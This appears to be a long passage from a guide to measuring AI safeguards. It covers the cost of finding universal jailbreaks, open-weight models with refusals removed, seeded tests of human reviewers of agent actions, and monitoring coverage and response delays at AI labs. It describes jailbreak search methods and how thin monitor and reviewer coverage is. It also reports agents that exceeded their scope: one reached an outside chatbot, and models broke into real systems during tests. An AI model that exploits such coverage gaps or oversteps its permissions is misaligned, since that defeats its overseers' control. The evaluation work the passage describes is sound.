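More capable models are not reliably harder to attack. The Institute compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to human attackers in a public contest, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It attributes the differences mostly to how much developers invest in their defences. Davies expects attackers to keep improving too, so a figure for how many hours an attack takes goes out of date even if the model does not change.

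### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's comparison measures the effort in dollars. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and assembled 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced tester designed another 500.

The test requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The team first tried each combination on eight requests in a domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they ran it on the full set of 72. They called it universal if it succeeded on at least three quarters of that set.

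| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert designs | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert found far more jailbreaks but no new kinds of weakness. Across Grok and Gemini, the expert designs and the random ones worked best in almost exactly the same domains. A buyer with a small budget could therefore use cheap automated tests to find a model's weak domains before paying for expert testing.

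The $58 and $278 are averages: the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

The team assumed that the attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise tests it on 95 more, for a total of 103. Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents, one combination in ten passes the first check, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination, so the expected cost is $0.05 × 50 × 17.5, or about $44. The team then raised the estimate if the successful combinations were close variants of one another, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same idea by chance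 than one of ten different ideas.

The cost of breaking a model depends heavily on the method used. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber domain, whereas the second method gives $206. Grok remained the cheapest to break, and Gemini the next cheapest, under every setting the team tried. The announcement also says the $58 attack works in every domain, but the technical report required success in only one, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

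The $14,000 figure is a lower limit set by how far the team searched. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still work, and the toolkit can produce more than 100 million. The team reported the same lower limit for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the random search also found nothing. The figure therefore cannot show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

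Timm and colleagues warn that a model may be insecure even if it has no known universal jailbreak and meets the Minimal Standard they built on these tests. They left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies. Such attacks cost more to run but can work better against strong defences. They also tested models only in chat, not as agents. They calculated prices for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so the prices are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attack would cost.

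The automated grading probably missed some jailbreaks as well. People who checked a sample of answers found that the automated judge had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and fall below the threshold. The sample included no successful jailbreaks of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so it can't be used to estimate the judge's miss rate for those models.

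Individual attacks can still succeed against a model with no known universal jailbreak. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that Fable 5 gave harmful answers in 2.72% of 15,652 attempts. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result because FAR.AI looked for one method that worked on most requests in a domain, while a 2.72% success rate can come from hundreds of attacks that each worked on a single request. Franco's successful attacks also included the adjusting kind that FAR.AI had excluded, and the requests covered many more types of harm.

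### What a developer's own attack tests can show

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI ran the same attacks on both models, this is good evidence that Astra resists those attacks better. A developer can also rerun the same attacks after each update to check whether old jailbreaks have started working again.

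The result is much weaker evidence about attacks that OpenAI has not seen, because a developer builds its tests from the attacks it knows and may have trained the model on similar ones. OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of requests or the mix of attacks. A low average failure rate also does not rule out a universal jailbreak. If the set had contained 12 attack methods in equal numbers, and one always worked while the other 11 never did, the failure rate would have been 8.3%, close to Astra's.

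A buyer should ask for separate results for each attack method, and which methods, if any, the developer kept out of training. It should also ask which safeguards were on during testing. OpenAI presented the 91.5% as an improvement in the model itself. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 41% of OpenAI's cyber tests, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it attacked the same model through OpenAI's public service. Classifiers probably explain part of that difference, but the two organisations also used different attacks, so the results can't show how much.

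### Why protection differs between types of harm

A model that resists attack in one domain may be easy to break in another. The AI Security Institute needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, but only 10 minutes to find one for other harmful requests. This is partly because classifiers, like Astra's, may cover only some types of misuse. Developers can also defend a domain more strictly if it has few legitimate uses, because doing so blocks fewer harmless requests.

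FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of finding a first universal jailbreak show a similar pattern.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

A model update can strengthen refusals in one domain without strengthening them in others. The expert designs included ten universal jailbreaks for biology that worked on Grok 4.3 and none that worked on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, about as many universal jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

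Biology is not always the best-defended domain, however. In Gray Swan's tests of models from November 2026, attacks succeeded slightly more often in biology than in chemistry. The rates were 6.2% in biology and 5.7% in chemistry for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 2.9% and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 3.3% and 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The biology test may have used stronger attacks, but the results are a reason not to assume that a domain is safe because it usually gets the most attention.

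A buyer should therefore look for results on the harm it is worried about. If nobody has tested for that harm, the developer's weakest published result is a more cautious guide than its best one. The heater retailer needs to commission its own attack test, because a biological weapons test cannot show how its chatbot would respond to someone determined to bypass a safety cut-off.

### When the attacker holds the weights

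An open-weight model gives attackers access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker who changes the weights to remove the trained refusals does not need a jailbreak. The AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for one open-weight model in 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed model. Researchers also benefit from this weakness. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft many of its harmful test requests.

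Suppose the heater retailer runs its chatbot on an open-weight model on its own servers. A customer who can only type into the chat window cannot change the weights, so refusals still offer some protection and the retailer can measure them in the usual way. An employee or intruder with access to the server can replace the model with a version that never refuses. An outsider can also download the same model and practise attacks on it privately, as many times as they like and without risking an account ban. The retailer's logs might then contain only the attempt that worked.

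The retailer's refusals do almost nothing to stop someone from getting dangerous information from the model, because that person can run a copy without them. Closed models can have a milder version of this problem when a developer lets customers train them further or offers an interface with fewer safeguards. One possible remedy is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The Institute cites early evidence that this can work without damaging useful abilities, but considers it unclear how precisely developers can target the removal.

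### Why compliance is not the same as harm

All of these tests count answers, and an answer may not lead to harm. The Institute cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the measure does not capture whether the information is accurate or usable by a novice. FAR.AI's graders checked that an answer was relevant and specific enough for an expert to assess, but not that it was correct. Even with correct instructions, an attacker may lack the materials, skill or time to carry them out.

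Counting on jailbroken answers to be wrong would be unwise. Under the universal jailbreaks the Institute found, models gave information nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Timm and colleagues note that earlier research found jailbreaks could make a model's answers worse, but newer work suggests this effect disappears as models become more capable.

Developers have started to grade jailbreaks by severity instead of only counting them. Anthropic published an early draft of such a framework when it redeployed Fable 5. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, the scope of the jailbreak and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Under such a scheme, a method that always extracts insults could rank below one that occasionally produces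 a working cyberattack.

Harm also depends on what the attacker could get elsewhere. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another, so a strong refusal may only send them to a model with weaker safeguards. An organisation therefore prevents less harm by refusing to give out general information, although it may still have legal or ethical reasons to refuse. But an attacker who wants a company's customer records cannot get them from another company's chatbot, so an organisation whose AI system can reach such records should first test attacks that target them.

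## Measuring whether human reviewers recognise harm

Even a model that refuses well will produce some harmful outputs, and many organisations expect a person to catch them. Ordinary records rarely show how often reviewers do. When an engineer approves a harmful command and nothing visibly breaks, the log shows only another approval. An organisation can measure this with a seeded test, in which it plants known harmful items among normal ones and counts how many its reviewers catch.

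Many countries already require something similar at airports. Software inserts a fake image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a traveller's bag, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take extra training.

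### Designing a seeded test

The software company whose coding agent asks an engineer before running any command on the live database could test its engineers by planting harmful commands. One might delete real customer accounts along with test accounts, another might copy a backup to a public folder, and a third might run a script with an innocent name that resets passwords. The best items come from real incidents and near misses. They should vary in difficulty, because a test of only obvious disasters will make the reviewers look better than they are. Two people who know the policy should agree beforehand that each item breaks it. The software must also stop a planted command from running if the engineer approves it.

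The company should also plant some harmless items that look alarming, such as a command that deletes a temporary table. The heater retailer could likewise add invented transcripts, some harmful and some harmless, to the sample its employee reads every Friday.

The tester can tell reviewers that tests take place, but not when they happen or which kinds of harm they cover. Replacing a genuine prompt with a planted one is better than adding an extra prompt, which may look out of place. If planted items have unfamiliar account names or a slightly different layout, reviewers can learn to recognise the test rather than the harm. Reviewers also talk to one another, so the tester should retire an item once a few of them have seen it and share results only after the test is over.

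Planting too many harmful items in a test can raise the catch rate it is supposed to measure, especially for harms that resemble the planted ones. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among L-shapes, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a planted T to 250 ordinary ones made the students better at finding the ordinary Ts. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the more often the researchers planted a target, the more participants improved at finding it.

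One planted item in every 200 prompts is a sensible upper limit. At that rate, if 20 engineers each answered 100 prompts a day, the company would collect 200 results in 20 working days.

If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* planted items, the approximate 95% confidence interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error is widest when reviewers catch about half the items. At that rate, 100 items give a margin of about 10 percentage points and 400 items give about 5.

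Like the rule of three, this formula assumes independent results, and ten results from the same engineer are not independent. To allow for this, a tester can divide the number of items by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of items each reviewer saw, and *ρ* measures how alike one reviewer's results are, usually from 0 (no more alike than results from different reviewers) to 1 (all the same). If 20 engineers see ten items each and *ρ* is 0.2, the 200 results give about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 7 points to 12. Adding reviewers therefore improves the estimate more than giving the same reviewers extra items. The company should also avoid ranking individuals on so few items. An engineer who catches seven out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 40% to 89%, by Wilson's method, which suits small samples better than the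 simple formula.

The tester must measure false alarms as well, just as for a model or a classifier. Psychologists separate a person's ability to tell two kinds of item apart, called sensitivity (*d′*), from how much evidence the person needs before raising an alarm, called the criterion (*c*):

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Suppose Ana catches 80% of harmful commands and wrongly stops 20% of harmless ones, while Ben catches 50% and wrongly stops 5%. Their sensitivity is almost the same, at about 1.7 for Ana and 1.6 for Ben, although Ana's catch rate is much higher. Ben's criterion is 0.8 and Ana's is 0, which means that Ben needs more evidence before he objects. Clearer instructions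 might be enough to make him object on less evidence. A reviewer whose sensitivity is close to zero cannot tell harmful commands from harmless ones, and needs training or better information.

### The 1,053-tester experiment

Anthropic ran a large seeded test before it made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier checks each action so that the user does not have to approve it.

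Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

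The testers blocked the planted command 143 times (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Each tester saw only one planted command, so the simple formula for 95% intervals applies, giving 11.5% to 15.7% for the testers and 87.1% to 90.9% for the classifier. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

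Testers also did worse as their sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic did not publish the number of testers in each group, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals for these two figures. It also did not report whether it randomised when each tester saw the dangerous command. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline may reflect differences between testers rather than time spent working.

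The testers were not protecting their own code and would not have to repair any damage, which probably lowered their catch rate compared with that of developers at work. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to catch than a subtle one. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for any particular team. Even so, chance cannot explain a result as lopsided as 800 to 6, and developers at work would need more than six times the testers' catch rate to match the classifier.

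Because each tester saw only one planted item, the experiment also cannot show how the ability to catch harm varies between people. One tester in seven may have been reliably alert while the rest never looked, or every tester may have had about a one in seven chance of catching the item. An employer could address the first problem by choosing better reviewers, but not the second.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was about to replace manual approval with the product it was testing. A buyer should ask how Anthropic chose the commands and whether it had developed the classifier on similar ones. A buyer should also ask how often the testers and the classifier blocked harmless commands, which Anthropic did not report for this experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

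### Two smaller tests with better results

People did much better in a test reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). One group of 34 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a short simulation of a day and approved or denied each of its 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The participants blocked these 59.6% of the time and wrongly blocked 5.9% of the actions the task required.

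Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They read plain descriptions instead of commands and answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which included an unwanted action. Some of the unwanted actions were mild enough that a real user might have welcomed them. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, participants blocked about 68% of the unwanted actions.

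Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted defects in code that an AI agent wrote for 36 programmers. In two of each programmer's six tasks, the code passed the checks on screen but broke a less obvious requirement. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%.

Programmers were usually confident even when they missed the defect, rating their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 failed tasks. An organisation therefore cannot replace a seeded test by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent was more informative than confidence. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there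 were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Deferring to the machine

A seeded test shows how often reviewers miss harm, but not why. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes and overlook evidence against it.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 2,784 online workers caught errors in greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures and put in known errors, but the workers believed an AI had extracted the figures. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

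These results do not show how many of the misses came from trusting the AI, because no group checked the same figures without an AI label. The 31% is probably due more to difficulty than to trust. One correct figure took specialist knowledge to verify, and only 21% of workers accepted it, so on that item they trusted the supposed AI too little.

Better evidence of automation bias comes from a survey that 1,230 of the workers had completed at least a week earlier. Workers who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did. This is a correlation, but it held after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Workers who had the extra work of supplying the right figure whenever they rejected a wrong one let more errors through, though they also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference,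 but it was only £0.75.

Studies of experts are more reassuring. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four with little or none. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine also used experts on realistic tasks, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Another five of the nine recruited online workers, who had little stake in the answer and an incentive to finish quickly.

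The studies Ziadeh and Knoche compared also differed in other ways. Most of those that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a fact and may make anyone rely on the machine. Their review is still a good reason not to apply results from online workers directly to doctors or database engineers. Anthropic's testers fall between these groups because they were professionals working on code that did not matter to them.

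A related problem is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The participants answered once alone and again after questioning an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. But the model's answers were right 75% of the time, so the participants would have done slightly better by always accepting them.

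Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's own answer and did better on questions the model had got wrong, although their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Since Recchia and colleagues assigned people to the two groups at random, this is fairly direct evidence that seeing only one side makes reviewers worse at catching the model's mistakes.

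Extra research may not correct the bias. In a second study, 106 freelancers spent around 20 minutes researching each question online after seeing the model's answer. They became more confident in that answer even when it was wrong. An organisation that requires reviewers to "verify" AI outputs should therefore test whether those reviewers catch planted errors, not only whether they did the checking. However, these were factual questions, and people may find it easier to reject a dangerous action than a plausible legal answer.

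### Reviewing for too long

Reviewers may also stop reading closely once they have approved many similar items, a process called habituation. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

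The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which Yu and colleagues attribute mostly to a longer queue, not closer reading. They consider three explanations for the pattern: reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, a growing workload pushed reviewers towards approval, or reviewers had fallen into a habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments.

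A reviewer who had correctly concluded that an agent writes good code would also approve more and comment less, which weakens that argument. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since the same projects approved less human-written code over the period. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller either. But the agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' code improved.

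Anthropic's experiment largely avoids this problem, because a clearly dangerous command is just as dangerous after 50 prompts as after five. The fall from 17% to 5% is therefore stronger evidence of habituation than the change in code reviews, even though it is uncertain who reached the later prompts.

Reviewers' attention can recover after an obvious error, but perhaps only briefly. In the test by Dissanayake and colleagues, some tasks contained an obvious error that failed the on-screen checks. When the very next task had a hidden defect, programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a tester should not plant test items just after a real incident, when reviewers may be unusually alert.

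### Harm that seldom appears

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they are not tired. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1% of them.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose sharply, meaning they needed more evidence before they reported one. Their sensitivity did not change reliably, so they could still tell a target from a distraction about as well as when targets were common. In the earlier example, this would be like Ana starting to judge as Ben does. The combined estimate may exaggerate the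 effect, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because journals favoured striking results.

Caruso and colleagues found no evidence that experts were less affected than novices. Automation bias, by contrast, seems to be weaker among experts. Expertise may help a reviewer disagree with a machine without protecting them from the effect of seeing 500 harmless items in a row. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity is only one reason those jobs are difficult.

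Feedback after every item made the shift larger. People who are told "correct, nothing there" after almost every item learn to expect nothing. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets with feedback improved detection. This is compatible with the first finding because every planted trial contained a target, which made targets seem more common.

Reading a command differs from searching an X-ray, so the effect on people reviewing AI commands may be larger or smaller. Most of the experiments showed targets 2% to 5% of the time, whereas dangerous commands are probably much rarer in ordinary work. The best comparison within AI review may be between Yan's participants, who saw unwanted actions in 39% of prompts, and Anthropic's testers, who saw one planted command in a whole session. Too much else differed between the two tests to say how much of the gap came from rarity. An organisation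 can measure the effect by planting items at two rates. If reviewers catch a much larger share at the higher rate, their ordinary catch rate is probably lower than either result.

### Prompts that do not show the consequences

An alert reviewer cannot catch harm that the approval prompt does not reveal. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found this problem in some of them. The reports included wiped drives, lost personal documents and leaked passwords.

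Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, so nobody reviewed the action. Prompts that did not show what a command would do contributed to 31, or about 11% of all the reports. Some reports involved both problems. These figures do not measure how often prompts mislead people in general, because users do not report harm they never notice and have no reason to report a dangerous command they blocked.

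The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that few people pay attention to or understand the permissions an app requests when they install it, and that people tend to accept consent messages that resemble familiar boilerplate. It also cites recent work showing that an agent can carry out a different action from the one the user approved. When that happens, even a reviewer who fully understood the prompt has not approved what the agent did.

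A seeded test can show whether engineers miss harmful commands because the prompt is unclear or because they aren't paying attention. The software company could show half its engineers the planted commands alone, and the other half the same commands with a plain statement of what each one does, such as "deletes 4,200 customer records". If the second group catches far more, the company should change the prompt before blaming the engineers. If both groups miss most of the commands, better wording alone will not solve the problem.

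### What an approval rate can prove

Organisations that have never run a seeded test often still have approval rates. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic argues that a rate this high suggests many users are clicking by reflex. Its experiment supports that view, but the approval rate alone does not, because most prompts are for safe commands that a careful reviewer would also approve.

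Suppose a team answers 10,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous.

| How the team reviews | Dangerous commands stopped | Harmless commands stopped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and rejects only danger | 10 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Reads everything, and also rejects commands it finds clumsy | 10 | 290 | 97% |
| Rejects clumsy commands and never checks for danger | 0 | 300 | 97% |

The two teams with the same approval rate provide very different levels of protection, and the team that makes no mistakes has the highest approval rate. Setting a target for rejections could make review worse, because reviewers can meet it most easily by rejecting harmless commands.

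*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval of an agent's actions may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An approval rate also leaves out every action that ran without an approval prompt.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people don't approve everything a machine puts in front of them. A plan describes the work in terms the user can judge, and it probably arrives less often and at a more natural moment to stop and think. But users may reject a plan because they want a different design or have changed their minds, so the 39% does not show that they would notice a dangerous step in one. To find out, an organisation would have to plant dangerous steps in plans as well.

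An approval rate can prove one useful thing when someone also knows how many items deserved rejection. Reviewers cannot catch more harmful items than the total number they reject, so:

catch rate ≤ rejection rate / base rate

If a later audit finds that 6% of a team's prompts were harmful and the team rejected only 3% of all prompts, it caught at most half of the harmful ones. It may have caught none, since every prompt it rejected could have been harmless. If only 0.1% of the prompts were harmful, the team could have caught all of them or none with the same 3% rejection rate. Only a seeded test or an audit of individual decisions can then show whether the team recognises harm.

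## Measuring how much reaches a reviewer and what happens next

A reviewer who can recognise every harmful output still prevents nothing if the output never reaches them, or if nobody acts on their warning until the damage is done. Review stops a harmful output only if the case reaches a person, the person recognises the harm, and someone acts in time. The three shares multiply:

share of harm stopped = share that reaches a person × share of those recognised × share of those acted on in time

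Suppose 80% of harmful cases reach a reviewer, the reviewer recognises 60% of those, and someone acts in time on half of the recognised cases. Review then stops 24% of the harm. Raising recognition to 90% would increase that to 36%, while acting in time on every recognised case would increase it to 48%.

A seeded test of reviewers measures only recognition, and the heater retailer example shows how much the other two shares matter. Suppose the retailer's chatbot has 2,000 conversations a week and the employee reads 100 of them, chosen at random, every Friday. If the chatbot explains how to bypass a safety cut-off, the employee has a 5% chance of reading that conversation. An employee who recognises 80% of the harmful answers they read will notice only 4% of all such answers, often too late to help the customer. The Friday review works better against a repeated fault. If the chatbot gives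 the same advice 20 times, the employee has about a 56% chance of noticing it at least once, and the retailer can then fix the chatbot.

### What to log

An organisation can calculate most of what it needs from five quantities.

| Quantity | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged cases divided by all cases | Leaving out cases that no monitor checked |
| Share of flags read | Flags a person opened divided by all flags | Counting flags that software closed |
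| Time from event to flag | From the output or action to the flag | Starting the clock at the flag |
| Time from flag to review | From the flag to a person opening it | Ignoring flags that nobody has opened yet |
| Time from review to action | From opening the flag to stopping the harm | Stopping the clock at the decision |

If people read only flagged cases, the first two quantities multiply to give coverage, the share of all cases that reach a reviewer. The share flagged is easy to overstate, because a monitor's log contains only the traffic it checked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an extreme case. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use disabled Anthropic's biological weapons safeguards for about 50,000 contractors, who had roughly 133 million exchanges with its models. It also turned off logging,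 so no flag from this traffic could reach a reviewer. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no misuse that had given an attacker usable help, but for eleven months reviewers could have mistaken the lack of flags for evidence that no harm was occurring. An organisation can guard against this by comparing the number of cases its monitor checked with an independent count, such as the number of requests it paid for.

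### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough figures to estimate coverage for the AI agents that write code and do research inside the two companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles these figures for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The figures do not cover customers' conversations with Claude or ChatGPT.

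At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore read between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts.

Pistillo and colleagues used Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* for the flagging rate and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for the number read. The figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They may not describe exactly the same traffic, because Anthropic was expanding its monitoring at about that time. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models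 as agents.

For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding trajectories (records of an agent's steps) went to a further stage of review. They inferred this range from OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its coding agents. The two estimates don't give a buyer a sound basis for ranking the companies, because one counts transcripts that people read and the other counts cases that the monitoring system escalated.

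### Why a low share does not prove that harm is missed

Preventing harm depends on the share of harmful cases that reach a reviewer, which can be far higher than the share of all cases that do. Suppose agents produce 50 million transcripts in a week and 20 of them are harmful. If the monitor flags 18 of those and a second filter passes on 16 of the 18, then 80% of the harmful cases reach reviewers, who might read only 50 transcripts in total, or one in a million.

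The same 50 readings would be far too few if 1,000 transcripts were harmful, because reviewers could then see at most 5% of them. In general:

share of harmful cases that reach a person ≤ cases read / harmful cases

Anthropic has a second filter. ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the August report, explains that it removes false positives before the remaining cases reach the company's researchers. The coverage figures count only dedicated safety review, so they leave out any harm an engineer catches when checking an agent's code before adding it to a product.

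Reading more transcripts at random would show little about whether the filters work. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and found no harm, the harmful share could still be as high as 0.1% (by the rule of three, with 95% confidence), or about 50,000 transcripts in a week of 50 million. Sampling discarded flags would be more useful, because harm is probably more common there. But even if reviewers found no harm in 300 discarded flags, there could still be about 1,000 harmful ones among 100,000.

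Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the whole process by having a company plant flaws throughout its agents' activity and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. The company should also record the stage at which each missed flaw was lost. Suppose it plants 100 flaws, the monitor flags 80, the filter passes 30 of those to reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 24. The filter lost 50 flaws and the reviewers missed only 6, so training the reviewers would barely help.

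Neither company appears to have published such a test. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated the steps in which AI summarises flagged transcripts and people review them, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. The low coverage figures are a good reason to ask for a seeded test but cannot replace one.

### Measuring the delays

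"In time" means before the harm happens, so an organisation has to compare its delays with how quickly each kind of harm develops. One OpenAI incident shows why it needs to measure all three delays separately. When an internal agent reached an outside chatbot, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the agent two and a half hours after that. A company that measured only the time to review would have reported 18 minutes and missed almost 90% of the delay.

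In other cases, the longest delay comes before anything is flagged. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found the incidents after it began searching its past tests in July 2026, prompted by a similar failure at OpenAI. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar dates the earliest incident to April, about three months before anyone noticed. Casar also argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply to him suggests that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

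Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to identify four affected tests. Reading them all at 50 a week would take about 185,000 years, so people could not have done this search by reading alone. But the automated search began only after another company's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look.

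An average delay can hide the cases that matter most. If a team acts on nine cases within an hour and takes ten days over the tenth, the average is about a day, though no case took close to that long. The team should report the share of cases it handled before a deadline chosen for that type of harm. It should count flags still unopened after the deadline as failures, because leaving them out would make a growing backlog look like a fast response.

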